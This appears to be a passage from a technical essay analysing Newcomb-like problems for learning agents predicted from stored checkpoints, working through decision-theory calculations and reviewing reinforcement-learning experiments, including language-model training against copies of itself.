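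### How much evidence one choice provides

All that matters under evidential decision theory is how far the agent's choice should change its estimate of what the checkpoint did. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. This is evidence that the next toss will also land heads, although one toss has no influence on the other. In the agent's case, the unknown bias corresponds to p. Suppose that training has not changed p since the checkpoint, and that the agent starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

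Before the agent chooses, the chance that it one-boxes is 1/2. The chance that both it and the checkpoint one-box is the average of p², which is 1/3. So if the agent one-boxes, the probability that the box is full is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. A similar calculation gives 1/3 if it two-boxes. The difference is 1/3, so evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing when K/M is below 1/3.

With the classic payoffs, the agent expects about $667,000 from one-boxing and $334,000 from two-boxing. With the small payoffs, it expects 6.67 from one-boxing and 8.33 from two-boxing, so evidential decision theory recommends two-boxing, as causal decision theory does.

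Now suppose the agent sees n cached rollouts of the checkpoint before it chooses, while the predictor uses another rollout that the agent has not seen. If 7 out of 10 rollouts show one-boxing, the probability of a full box is 9/13 if the agent one-boxes and 8/13 if it two-boxes, a difference of 1/13. In general the difference is 1/(n + 3), whatever the rollouts show, because either choice counts as one more observation for the agent.

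| Rollouts seen | Rise in the chance of a full box | Expected gain from one-boxing, classic payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | $332,333 |
| 10 | 1/13 | $75,923 |
| 100 | 1/103 | $8,709 |
| 997 | 1/1,000 | $0 |
| 2,000 | 1/2,003 | −$501 |

The agent should one-box only while n is below 997. Once n reaches 997, the agent knows p so well that one more choice would barely change its estimate.

A more general rule gives the same figures. If m is the agent's average estimate of p, one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by

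Var(p) / (m(1 − m)).

The denominator is the total variance of a single choice, with one-boxing counted as 1 and two-boxing as 0. The numerator is the part of that variance due to not knowing p. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing when this fraction exceeds K/M. The fraction is (1/12)/(1/4) = 1/3 for the uniform prior and 1/(n + 3) after n rollouts, as before.

The fraction is 1 if the agent knows that its policy always makes the same choice but doesn't know which, and 0 if it knows that p is exactly 0.6. It is undefined if the agent is certain that p is 0 or 1, because the theory cannot evaluate an action with no chance of happening. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that such an agent does whatever it was certain it would do.

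The predictor's rule also matters. Suppose it fills the box when most of a very large, unseen cache shows one-boxing. The box is then full almost exactly when p is above one half, which has probability 3/4 given one-boxing and 1/4 given two-boxing. The difference of 1/2 only just matches K/M under the small payoffs.

The agent's choice is no evidence about the prediction if the predictor uses the same rollouts that the agent has seen. If 7 of 10 rollouts show one-boxing and the predictor picks one at random, the box is full with probability 0.7 whatever the agent does. Evidential decision theory then recommends two-boxing after a single rollout, even with the classic payoffs.

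### Drift between checkpoints

Training can weaken the evidence further by making the old p a poor guide to the present one. In a simple model, each update has a 1 per cent chance of replacing p with an independent draw from the uniform distribution. After L updates, the chance that the old p has survived is s = 0.99^L, and one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by s/3. The increase is about 0.12 at a lag of 100 updates. With the classic payoffs and no rollouts, the agent should still one-box at lags of up to about 580 updates.

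If the agent has also seen n rollouts of the old checkpoint, the rise is at most s/(n + 3). At a lag of 100, evidential decision theory therefore stops recommending one-boxing after at most 363 rollouts, compared with 996 without drift.

Drift weakens the evidence only if the agent can't predict it. Suppose the agent knows that training has changed its probability of one-boxing from p to p², for example from 0.8 to 0.64, but doesn't know the old p. With a uniform prior over the old p, the box is full with probability 3/4 if the agent one-boxes and 3/8 if it two-boxes. The difference is slightly larger than it would be without drift. The fall in p under REINFORCE is partly predictable, although each sampled update adds noise.

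Evidential and functional decision theory also recommend different choices in this example. The old and new policies one-box with different probabilities, so on a strict reading they are different functions, and functional decision theory recommends two-boxing. The old policy's choice is still evidence about the new one's, so with the classic payoffs evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing.

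### The tickle defence

The effect of the rollouts resembles one that the philosopher Ellery Eells described in the early 1980s. He argued that evidential decision theory recommends two-boxing to an agent that knows itself well enough. Huttegger explains the idea with an imaginary tickle in the little finger, which the player feels only if the million is in the box. A player who has checked for the tickle learns nothing more about the box from their own choice.

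Eells argued that a rational agent always has a "metatickle", which is knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. Those beliefs and desires lead to the choice, and the predictor can foresee the choice only through them, so once the agent knows them, the choice adds no further evidence. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* quotes his condition for this, that the decision maker "monitors" the relevant aspects of deliberation.

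In the checkpoint task, p acts as the common cause because it governs both the old copy's choice and the present one. The tickle defence describes an agent that knows p exactly, but the 1/(n + 3) formula shows that much less knowledge is enough. With the classic payoffs, 997 rollouts are enough to remove the case for one-boxing, and with the small payoffs and a uniform prior, the agent needs no rollouts.

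Several philosophers objected that agents often lack the knowledge that Eells required. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis and John Pollock argued that some agents don't choose according to their beliefs and desires, or don't know what these are. Paul Horwich added that an agent may know its beliefs and desires without knowing how they produce a choice. These objections have some force for a language model, which might describe its goals correctly but be unable to tell whether it one-boxes 60 or 90 per cent of the time. They have less force against evidence from rollouts, which record what the agent chose regardless of how it reached that choice.

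*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses a harder case, due to Bas van Fraassen. In a prisoner's dilemma, each prisoner may fail to carry out their choice, and their tendencies to slip are correlated. This correlation remains even when their beliefs and desires are known, because those don't fully determine the slips. A randomised policy can make similar slips. If the old and present copies slip at the same unknown rate, enough rollouts will reveal that rate, since p already includes the slips.

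Rollouts don't help, however, if both copies use the same random number. Suppose the agent knows that p is exactly 0.6 for both. The old copy one-boxed if and only if the present one does, so evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing even though the agent has nothing left to learn about p. Eells's 1982 defence of the theory assumed that the effects of a common cause are independent once the cause is known. A shared random number violates this assumption if p is taken as the cause. Eells and Sober defend the theory without the assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (online 2022).

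Brian Skyrms raised a different objection, which Huttegger sets out in detail. It concerns an agent that gradually shifts toward whichever action currently looks better, and whose choice becomes weaker evidence as it grows more certain what it will do. While the agent is undecided, one-boxing looks better, so it moves toward one-boxing. As it grows more confident, the evidence weakens until the two actions look equally good, and deliberation stops there.

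For example, suppose x is the agent's probability that it will two-box, and one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 3.2x(1 − x). This increase is 0.8 when the agent is undecided (x = 0.5) and zero when it is certain. With the small payoffs, an agent that starts undecided gets stuck at about x = 0.19. With the classic payoffs, it gets stuck at about x = 0.0003, almost sure that it will one-box. Neither agent reaches the firm decision to two-box that Eells expected.

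Huttegger responds by letting the evidence fade as deliberation goes on, whether or not the agent becomes certain of its choice. Under his conditions, an evidential reasoner ends up two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. He doesn't claim that this reconciles evidential and causal decision theory everywhere, and the two may still differ if the predictor knows more about the agent's decision-making than the agent does. A checkpoint predictor could easily know more. For example, it might sample the saved copy 10,000 times while the agent sees none of the results and may not be able to work them out by deliberation alone.

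### What one-boxing in training reveals

An agent that one-boxes throughout training might do so to influence later predictions, because it treats its choice as evidence of what the checkpoint chose, or because it assumes that the checkpoint computes the same function it does. It might also have no view about predictors and one-box only because it stopped exploring early or because training assigned credit to whole policies.

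How the designer calculates the reward is another possible explanation. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise its score from an overseer. If the overseer sees how much money the agent received, the agent's own decision theory determines what it does, but if the overseer sees only the action and has to estimate the money, the overseer's decision theory determines what the agent does.

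With the classic payoffs and a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, an overseer who uses evidential decision theory scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. The agent's action causes the score, so even a causal reasoner one-boxes. An overseer who uses causal decision theory scores two-boxing 1,000 higher than one-boxing, so even an evidential reasoner two-boxes. Training on an overseer's estimates could therefore produce either behaviour in either kind of agent.

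Paying out the actual contents of the boxes removes this ambiguity, but it doesn't show whether an agent one-boxes as an investment in later rounds or because it treats its choice as evidence about the current boxes. Ordinary rounds can't separate these reasons, because evidential decision theory also counts the later boxes that a choice will fill. A known last round is a better test, because one-boxing then has no later benefit. A causal reasoner that had been investing should switch to two-boxing, while an evidential reasoner with little knowledge of p should continue to one-box under the classic payoffs.

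The designer can also keep the later rounds but give their rewards to another agent. A causal reasoner that cares only about its own reward then has no reason to invest, but its choice is still evidence about its own box. The experiments with small learners use context swapping, which similarly separates a learner from the later effects of its actions.

The table gives the expected choices under the classic payoffs for an agent that values later rounds and cares only about its own reward. The evidential reasoner has a uniform prior, p has not drifted, and the predictor uses a rollout the agent has not seen. The agent has seen 10 other rollouts, except in the last column.

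| Reasoning | Later boxes pay the agent | Last round | Later boxes pay another agent | Last round, 2,000 rollouts seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | One-boxes | Two-boxes | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |
| Evidential | One-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxes | Two-boxes |
| Functional, same function | One-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxes | One-boxes |
| Functional, different function | One-boxes | Two-boxes | Two-boxes | Two-boxes |

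The last column separates evidential reasoning from functional reasoning that treats the checkpoint and the present model as the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar split when both boxes are transparent. An evidential reasoner who sees the million takes both boxes, while a functional one still takes one, because the predictor forecast what it would do on seeing a full box. The comparison holds in the checkpoint task only if the checkpoint saw the same rollouts as the present model when it chose. Otherwise the two had different inputs, and a functional reasoner might two-box for that reason. The tests also can't distinguish a causal reasoner from a functional one that regards the checkpoint as a different function.

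Each test needs a control. An agent might one-box for another agent's benefit out of generosity, so the designer should also offer it a direct choice between keeping K and giving the other agent M, with no predictor involved. An agent might one-box in the last round out of habit, or because it doesn't believe that the round is the last. Varying the number of rollouts helps rule these out, since neither habit nor disbelief should make the agent choose differently at 10 rollouts than at 2,000. Testing just below and just above 997 would be less informative, because even modest drift moves the threshold by hundreds of rollouts.

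## Experiments with small learning agents

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) reports the published experiment closest to Newcomb's problem with a stored prediction. The learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Cooperating now lowers the present reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. If cooperating is one-boxing and defecting is two-boxing, this is Newcomb's problem with a predictor whose prediction is the learner's last action. Adding 1 to each reward and multiplying the result by 10 gives the small payoffs exactly, as the numbers in brackets show.

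| | Last action was to cooperate (box full) | Last action was to defect (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (one-boxing) | 0 (10) | −1 (0) |
| Defect (two-boxing) | 1/2 (15) | −1/2 (5) |

Krueger and colleagues designed this as a test for unwanted behaviour. They were worried about algorithms that improve their scores by changing their own future inputs, such as a news recommender that drives away the users whose clicks are hardest to predict. They set the learner's discount factor γ to 0 so that it would optimise only the present reward. They count a learner that mostly one-boxes as a failure, but a designer who wants one-boxing would count it as a success.

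They also call an incentive "present" if the behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if the learner would learn the behaviour with enough training. This distinction is close to the one between a one-boxing policy earning more and a learning update raising p. In their test the incentive to one-box is always present, and the experiments show which learners respond to it.

### REINFORCE with and without an outer loop

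The basic learner is REINFORCE with a single parameter, whose initial value is drawn at random so that p usually starts between about 0.27 and 0.73. It almost never learned to one-box. This agrees with the expected update of −K · p(1 − p), which doesn't depend on where the prediction comes from. Learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 1. Without noise, p would fall from 0.5 to 0.1 in about 27 updates at the highest rate and about 2,700 at the lowest.

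The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it ranks the learners by their latest reward, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts each learner's learning rate. Between these selections, each learner still trains by REINFORCE with γ = 0. This often produced one-boxing in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and more often with larger populations and shorter intervals. Short intervals allow more selections, and large populations are more likely to contain a few learners that one-box unusually often.

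Selection can favour one-boxing because it compares whole learners. Suppose one learner has p = 0.8 and another has p = 0.2, and neither has changed since the last step. Under the small payoffs, they average 9 and 6 respectively. On any step, each has a 16 per cent chance of earning 15 and a 16 per cent chance of earning 0, so those two scores don't distinguish them. But the first learner earns 10 in 64 per cent of steps and 5 in 4 per cent, while the second earns 10 in 4 per cent and 5 in 64 per cent.

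One-boxing appeared even when T was 1, so that selection acted on each reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favoured one-boxing because of a correlation between successive steps. A learner that one-boxes now probably one-boxed on the last step too, so its box is probably full. They illustrate this with five learners that all one-box at first and receive no REINFORCE updates. One of them, A1, switches to two-boxing and earns 15, so selection copies it over A2. On the next step A2 earns 15 and A1 earns 5, so selection copies A2 over A1.

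They stop there and state that the cycle repeats, but continuing the example by the same rules leads to a different outcome. The table uses the small payoffs.

| Step | A1 | A2 | Other three | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two-boxes, 15 | one-boxes, 10 | one-box, 10 | A2 becomes a two-boxer |
| 2 | two-boxes, 5 | two-boxes, 15 | one-box, 10 | A1 stays a two-boxer |
| 3 | two-boxes, 5 | two-boxes, 5 | one-box, 10 | A1 becomes a one-boxer |
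| 4 | one-boxes, 0 | two-boxes, 5 | one-box, 10 | A1 stays a one-boxer |
| 5 | one-boxes, 10 | two-boxes, 5 | one-box, 10 | A2 becomes a one-boxer |
| 6 | one-boxes, 10 | one-boxes, 0 | one-box, 10 | A2 stays a one-boxer |
| 7 | one-boxes, 10 | one-boxes, 10 | one-box, 10 | No differences remain |

Two-boxing spreads to one other learner and then dies out, which supports the authors' conclusion better than an endless cycle would. Because of the one-step lag, a one-boxer copied into a two-boxer's place faces an empty box and gets the lowest score of all on its first step. It survives here only because the best learners at that point are also one-boxers.

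Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop to separate the correlation from the effect of a longer time horizon. The loop adjusts the parameters to increase the total reward over the last T steps, and it produced one-boxing only when T was greater than 1. With a window of one step, the total reward includes the 5 that two-boxing adds but not the 10 that it removes from the next box. By the earlier condition on trial length, a window of two steps should only break even at these payoffs, so the incentive to one-box should begin at three steps.

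### A Q-learner with out-of-date averages

The other control experiment used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. The learner was ε-greedy with ε = 0.1 and used plain averages of past rewards, like the learner that stayed close to one-boxing under live prediction. In three of the first five runs, it kept one-boxing in about 80 to 90 per cent of rounds.

These runs persist because each average mixes rewards from periods when the learner was behaving differently. In a made-up example with averages close to those in the experiment, the learner has one-boxed 860 times in 1,000 rounds for a total reward of 8,000 and two-boxed 140 times for a total of 1,300. It one-boxed in the last round, so the next box is full.

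| Round | Box | Action | Reward | One-boxing average | Two-boxing average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 9.302 | 9.286 |
| 1,001 | full | two-boxes to explore | 15 | 9.302 | 9.326 |
| 1,002 | empty | two-boxes | 5 | 9.302 | 9.296 |
| 1,003 | empty | one-boxes | 0 | 9.292 | 9.296 |
| 1,004 | full | two-boxes | 15 | 9.292 | 9.336 |
| 1,005 | empty | two-boxes | 5 | 9.292 | 9.306 |
| 1,006 | empty | two-boxes | 5 | 9.292 | 9.276 |
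| 1,007 | empty | one-boxes | 0 | 9.281 | 9.276 |
| 1,008 | full | one-boxes | 10 | 9.282 | 9.276 |

The learner then keeps one-boxing until it next explores. At round 1,005, its average for two-boxing is still above 9.3, although two-boxing again would earn only 5. The average is out of date because it includes many rewards of 15 from boxes that earlier one-boxing had filled. Each reward of 5 lowers the two-boxing average by about 0.03, so a streak of two-boxing ends after a few rounds. An empty box lowers the one-boxing average by only about 0.01, because that average covers six times as many rounds.

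In the runs that kept one-boxing, both estimates stayed near −0.07, or 9.3 under the small payoffs. This fits the reported share of one-boxing. Each one-boxing round fills one later box, so the average reward over a long run is 5 plus 5 times the share of one-boxing. If both actions average 9.3, the whole run does too, so the share must be 0.86.

However, the result depended on a favourable start. Krueger and colleagues gave the learner one artificial memory of two-boxing with an empty box, and made sure that the first real box was full. The memory limits the learner's early estimate of two-boxing, so when it explores that action and gets a reward of 15, its average for two-boxing rises only to 10, the same as the reward for one-boxing. Without this kind of start, the learner always ended up two-boxing.

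Even with it, only 10 of 30 runs kept mostly one-boxing. In the others, the learner's estimates ended near 5.5 for two-boxing and 0.8 for one-boxing, again converted to the small payoffs. Early bad luck could explain some of these runs. An empty box after only four successful one-boxing rounds lowers the average from 10 to 8, and a few more empty boxes can push it below what steady two-boxing earns. After that, the learner one-boxes only when it explores, and it usually finds the box empty, so it keeps two-boxing.

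One-boxing lasted when the runs were extended from 3,000 to 50,000 steps, but the paper does not prove that it would last forever. Bell and colleagues' convergence theorem does not rule out permanent one-boxing here, because this learner never settles on a policy.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues also propose context swapping, which is meant to stop learners from benefiting from their effects on later rounds. N learners rotate through N copies of the environment and may change places at every step. Each learner then finds a box filled by another learner's action, and its own action fills a box for another. If N is larger than the selection interval T, no learner returns to the same copy before the next selection.

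Under the small payoffs, one-boxing now lowers a learner's own payoff by 5 and raises another learner's by 10. Population-based training ranks the learners against each other, so both effects count against the one-boxer. Swapping reduced one-boxing to nearly the level of plain REINFORCE in most settings, and it also worked with the outer REINFORCE loop. With swapping, none of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learners mostly one-boxed.

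The exceptions came from small populations with short selection intervals. With 10 learners and selection at every step, one-boxing still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time. This may be because selection overwrites two of the ten learners at each step, so the whole population can soon descend from a single learner. If that learner one-boxed, its descendants would be too similar for selection to remove the behaviour, leaving only the slower REINFORCE updates to reduce it.

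This also suggests that swapping could have a limited effect in ordinary training, where many parallel environments often share one policy. Rotating identical copies doesn't change how often the boxes are full, because every copy one-boxes with the same probability p. Swapping breaks the link between an action and the later reward of the learner that took it, but it breaks the link between a policy and its own boxes only if the learners have different policies.

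Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern outside reinforcement learning. In a prediction task, the best answer for each of two targets was zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one target removed the random variation in the other on the next step, making it easier to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected squared error. Models trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn to accept this extra error in exchange for an easier next step. Models trained with population-based training often did when the populations were large, and context swapping greatly reduced this behaviour.

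Swapping failed in their most realistic test, a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender's choices changed both what users liked and how often they returned. Over 20 runs, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the users faster. At equal accuracy, it changed them more than ordinary training did only once accuracy passed 60 per cent. Swapping did little to reduce this effect, and it made learning worse when used without population-based training. The authors think swapping is unsuitable there because the copies of the environment become different over time, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another. The plain Newcomb task does not have this problem because the boxes follow the same rule in every copy.

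### Learners that face a live prediction

Experiments without a lag help show which of these results depend on stored behaviour. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) built environments that simulate the agent and respond to what it would do in other circumstances. In one, a button appears in a quarter of turns, and the agent earns 1 for pushing it and −1 for not pushing it. In the other turns there is no button, and the environment simulates the agent to determine whether it would have pushed one. The agent earns −1 if it would have and 1 if not.

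When the button is there, pushing is always better, but an agent that always pushes averages −0.5 per turn and one that never pushes averages 0.5. Pushing adds 0.5 per turn but loses 1.5 through the simulation, so the task resembles Newcomb's problem with K/M equal to one third. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard algorithms for 100,000 steps with five random seeds each. An agent that pushes with fixed probability q averages 0.5 − q, which gives the last column.

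| Algorithm | Average reward per turn | Equivalent rate of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95 per cent |
| DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) | −0.467 | 97 per cent |
| A2C (a policy-gradient method) | −0.498 | nearly 100 per cent |
| PPO (a policy-gradient method) | −0.242 | 74 per cent |

All four did worse than an agent that pushes at random, which would average zero. Standard versions of these algorithms count future rewards, but that doesn't help much here because pushing a button affects the simulated copy only if a training update later changes the policy. Between updates, nothing in the agent's rewards counts against pushing. PPO lost less than the others but still clearly preferred pushing, at a rate of 74 per cent. These results support the earlier conclusion that removing the lag does not make per-action credit favour one-boxing.

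Bell and colleagues simulated learners in two other problems where the environment responds to the current policy. Most of their simulations use softmax learners, which choose actions with higher estimated values more often, and favour them more strongly as a parameter called the temperature falls. With two actions, the odds of choosing the first are e^((Q₁ − Q₂)/T), where Q₁ and Q₂ are the actions' estimated values and T is the temperature.

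In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, the traveller gets 10 for avoiding Death, 0 for meeting him in Damascus and 5 for meeting him in Aleppo. The only strongly ratifiable policy, which is also the optimal one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. Under that policy, each city is worth 6.67. Bell and colleagues set the temperature in round n to n^(−α), so a larger α means faster cooling. They counted a run as successful if the learner valued Aleppo at 5.5 or more after 5,000 rounds. That threshold separates the mixed policy from always going to Aleppo, which earns 5.

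The softmax learner reliably reached the mixed policy when cooling was slow enough. With faster cooling, a learner can become almost certain of one city before it has good estimates of both, and then it hardly ever tries the other. The success rate had a visible kink at α = 0.5, which was judged to be real after 510,000 runs at each of several closely spaced values of α. A possible explanation is that the random error in an average shrinks as n^(−0.5), the same rate at which the temperature falls when α = 0.5. If the temperature falls faster than that, the learner increasingly acts on chance differences between its estimates.

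Temperature matters in Newcomb's problem too, because it can hide which choice the agent is learning to prefer. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) summarises Bell and colleagues' results as showing that softmax Q-learning learns to defect against a copy of itself, which corresponds to two-boxing. But this may be hard to see if the classic payoffs are rescaled so that M is 1 and K is 0.001, and the temperature after n rounds is n^−0.3. Even with perfect estimates, the temperature would take ten billion rounds to fall to 0.001, and the learner would then still one-box with probability 0.27. In most practical training runs, it would seem to have no preference between one-boxing and two-boxing.

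### When failing to settle is better

The other simulations by Bell and colleagues use a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The opponent picks each action with the same probability as the learner. As in Newcomb's problem, the best policies are not ratifiable. If the learner always plays rock, so does the opponent, and the learner averages 0, but switching to paper against that opponent would earn 1. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to play each action a third of the time, which averages −3, the lowest of any policy.

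In five runs, softmax learners with slowly falling temperatures did not appear to settle. Bell and colleagues also ran ε-greedy learners with ε = 0.01, again using plain averages. These learners played rock, paper and scissors in streaks that grew longer over time. While a learner mostly plays rock, its occasional trials of paper mostly win, so paper's average gradually rises above rock's. The learner then switches to paper, and scissors' average starts to rise.

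The streaks lengthen for much the same reason as in fictitious play, since the average of a longer record takes more new rewards to change. But the opponent here uses the learner's current policy, so the delay comes entirely from the learner's own averages. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that neither learner converges.

The long streaks protect the ε-greedy learner from the worst policy, because its opponent nearly always plays the same action and most rounds are draws. The Q-learner in the test by Krueger and colleagues benefits similarly, since its out-of-date averages keep bringing it back to one-boxing. In both cases, more accurate estimates of each action's current value could lower the learner's reward. But this is an unreliable basis for training, as the 20 Q-learning runs that ended in two-boxing show.

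### Predictors with a stated accuracy

Some learners one-box without an outer loop because the environment links the prediction to the particular action taken. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen, 2016) studies an underwater robot that decides whether to repair an oil leak. Repairing corresponds to one-boxing, and the costs again make K half of M. The prediction is correct with a fixed probability whichever action the robot takes.

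SARSA and a learner that averages past rewards were trained for 10,000 rounds in each of 50 runs. Both learned to repair when the accuracy was well above 0.75 and not to repair when it was well below. At about 0.75, SARSA chose at random. This result is consistent with the experiments where per-action learners two-boxed. At an accuracy of 0.9, a one-boxing robot finds a full box 90 per cent of the time and a two-boxing robot 10 per cent of the time, so comparing the rewards of the two actions is enough to favour one-boxing. When the prediction is drawn independently from a checkpoint, however, both actions have the same chance of a full box.

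*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that compares whole policies. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of decision-making for agents that cannot assign a probability to every possibility. The agent keeps a set of possible descriptions of the world, calculates what each policy would earn under the least favourable one, and picks the policy with the best result.

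In their version of Newcomb's problem, M is 10 and K is 1. The predictor reads the agent's current policy and has an accuracy a between 0.5 and 1. It fills the box with probability

p(2a − 1) + (1 − a).

With perfect accuracy this equals p, and with an accuracy of 0.5 it is one half whatever the agent does. Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore adds M(2a − 1) to the expected contents of the box and gives up K. One-boxing is the better policy when

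a > 1/2 + K/(2M).

With these payoffs, the threshold accuracy is 0.55. Aryal and colleagues found that, averaged over 1,000 episodes, their agent one-boxed above this threshold and two-boxed below it. At an accuracy of 0.9, always one-boxing earns 9 a round and always two-boxing earns 2. The same formula gives a threshold of 0.75 for the small payoffs, as in the robot experiment, and 0.5005 for the classic ones. But a learner with per-action credit would two-box here at every accuracy, even 1, because the predictor responds to p, not to the sampled action.

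The experiment shows that an agent can choose well by comparing policies, but not that it can learn to do so from rewards. Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the full reward table and the predictor's accuracy, and they state that there is nothing to learn here. The pessimism of infra-Bayesianism also has little effect, because a fully known environment leaves no uncertainty to be pessimistic about. An ordinary agent that calculated each policy's expected reward from the same information would make the same choices.

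Such an agent's choice would also depend on what the designer tells it about the lag. If the agent assumes that the predictor reads its current policy, it one-boxes from the first round, and the lag soon makes no difference. If it knows that the predictor is using an old copy with a fixed p, and it plans for only one round, its current policy doesn't affect what is in the box, so two-boxing earns more.

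### Direct tests of lag

A search of the research literature and the web found no experiment that directly varies a Newcomb predictor's lag or snapshot interval. The search was not exhaustive, and work on self-play against delayed copies might contain something similar. The test by Krueger and colleagues varies the selection interval, the population size and the immediate payoff for cooperating, among other settings, but the lag is always one step. The predictors used by Bell, Alexander, Aryal and their respective colleagues respond to the current agent, and Meyer and colleagues varied accuracy rather than lag.

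The closest work on delayed responses is outside Newcomb's problem. Rank and colleagues compare three retraining algorithms in environments that adjust gradually to a deployed policy. Their new algorithm, Mixed Delayed Repeated Retraining, trains on combined samples from several deployments, which suits environments that respond slowly. They compare how many retrainings and samples each algorithm needs and how good a solution it guarantees, so they don't test whether the delay changes which action a learner prefers.

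*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* lists several methods that learn to cooperate with exact copies of themselves. However, it reports finding no earlier model of cooperation between agents that are similar but not identical, as an old checkpoint and the current policy usually are.

With a small change, the test by Krueger and colleagues could fill the box according to the action from L steps ago. The calculations in earlier sections predict that REINFORCE with one-round episodes would learn to two-box at the same average speed for every L. With long episodes and γ = 0.9, it should learn to one-box at a lag of 3 and to two-box at a lag of 12. One-boxing is ahead by about 2.3 at the shorter lag and behind by about 2.2 at the longer one, so the difference should be much easier to detect than at the threshold between six and seven rounds. An outer REINFORCE loop should need a window of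 more than 2L steps, which is more than 20 steps at a lag of 10.

The effect of population-based training is harder to predict. Each selection step replaces a fifth of the learners, so if these were chosen at random, only about 11 per cent of places in the population would keep the same learner for ten steps. At a lag of 10, most learners would therefore be scored on boxes filled according to a predecessor's behaviour. That should weaken selection for one-boxing, unless the predecessors were so similar to the current learners that it made no difference.

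## Experiments with language models

Unlike the small learners, a language model can reason in words about its predictor before it chooses, and training can change that reasoning as well as the choice. The most direct evidence comes from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note on training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself.

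### Training against copies

The experimenters used 32 prompts, each describing a one-shot dilemma between the model reading it and another instance of the same model given the same prompt. The prompts avoid words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "Newcomb", but Kimi reliably recognised the situation. In one prompt, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. The table shows the payoffs for this prompt, with the small payoffs in brackets.

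| | Copy cooperates (box full) | Copy defects (box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate (one-boxing) | 1 (10) | −1 (0) |
| Defect (two-boxing) | 2 (15) | 0 (5) |

Adding 1 to each payoff and multiplying by 5 gives the numbers in brackets, so this is Newcomb's problem with the small payoffs. The note describes the same equivalence. Defecting against a copy corresponds to two-boxing when the probability that the predictor fills the box equals the probability that the agent one-boxes. The match is exact only if defecting gains the same amount whatever the copy does, because the transparent box holds a fixed sum.

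Some prompts break this condition because they give 10 instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator. If the other payoffs stayed the same, a model that cooperates with probability p against an identical copy would earn 9p − 8p² on average. This average would rise from 1 to about 2.5 as p fell from 1 to 0.56, then decline if p fell further.

At each of 70 training steps, Kimi produced a group of 16 rollouts for every prompt. A rollout's score was the average payoff of its action against the actions of the other 15. The update reinforced each rollout in proportion to its score minus the group's average.

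Suppose 12 of the 16 rollouts cooperate. Each cooperator faces 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and scores 0.47, while each defector faces 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and scores 1.6. The group average is 0.75, so the update makes cooperation less likely and defection more likely.

The gap between the scores is 1.13 instead of 1 because a rollout is never paired with itself, so a defector is paired with one more cooperator than a cooperator is. In Newcomb terms, the gap is K + M/15. The second term is small here, but under the classic payoffs (K = $1,000 and M = $1,000,000) it would be about $66,700, a much stronger incentive against one-boxing than the $1,000 in the transparent box. The experimenters chose this scoring because it was stable and needed little compute, and they expected the alternatives to affect only the speed and stability of learning.

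Kimi converged on defection. One commenter on the note put the average reward at 0.95 before training and 0.001 after, and argued that a training method with this result must be badly broken. Others replied that, according to the theory of Bell and colleagues, standard reinforcement learning should behave this way. Each update improves the policy against the other copies as they currently are. The trained model would still outscore the original against any fixed opponent, but it now plays against copies that also defect.

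The copies in this experiment had no lag because they shared the same parameters and prompt, so each rollout's partners were exactly as likely to cooperate as it was. Training still favoured defection, as the expected update for a live prediction implies, so training can favour two-boxing even when the prediction is up to date.

### Changes in stated views

The experimenters also tested whether training changed what Kimi said about decision theory in the abstract. They asked it 1,000 times to name the correct theory, and after training it was 3.4 times as likely to choose causal decision theory. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a twin, it said yes in 18 of 20 samples after training and none of 20 before.

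They then used DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems that Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. The 407 capability questions test whether a model can work out, for example, what a given decision theory recommends in a given situation. The other 130, the attitude questions, ask for the model's own view, such as whether it would one-box. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that random guessing scores 40 per cent on the capability questions and that the attitude questions have no objectively correct answers.

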